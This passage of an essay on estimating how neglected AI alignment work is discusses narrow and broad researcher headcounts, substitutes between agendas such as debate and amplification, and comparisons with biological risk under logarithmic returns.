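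Narrow counts are also useful for leaving out work that would happen anyway. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good are likely to solve a problem. It considers neglect a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. The commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* who worked on hospital radiology described enormous commercial incentives to make models robust to unfamiliar images, and thought the safety community had moved towards this kind of work just as companies were taking it up. Companies have a similar reason to pay for post-training. An extra person in either area may mostly replace someone a company would have hired.

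A shortage of people working on one agenda is less serious when another agenda can do the same job. The same discussion gives the example of debate and amplification, two ways to supervise a strong AI with the help of other AI systems. The field could manage with few people on one if the other succeeded. Theory about what a network's goals are may have no substitute. A list of agendas with headcounts will not show which agendas have substitutes.

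Broad counts include useful work done under other names. Someone who counted only anti-ageing institutes would expect almost no progress on ageing and would be surprised by what biomedical research discovered. Similarly, a count of 12 is a bad basis for predicting whether anyone will learn to detect deception in AI systems, since most of the people trying work on interpretability, evaluations or a company's own models. Including them at an uncertain weight is better for such a forecast than leaving them out, which gives them a weight of zero.

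Comparing alignment with other causes also requires a broad count, or at least the same standard for each cause. One commenter under *Is AI safety still neglected?* reasoned that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk and returns are logarithmic, it should receive ten times the resources. This follows from k/R, because the next person does equal good in both fields only when R is proportional to k. On that view, a field with thousands of people can still be neglected if its problem is big enough. But the comparison works only if both headcounts are equally strict. If the count for alignment is 12 because everyone else works on it indirectly, the count for biological risk should include only people working directly on a pandemic that could end civilisation, and exclude those who track ordinary flu or make vaccines for known diseases.
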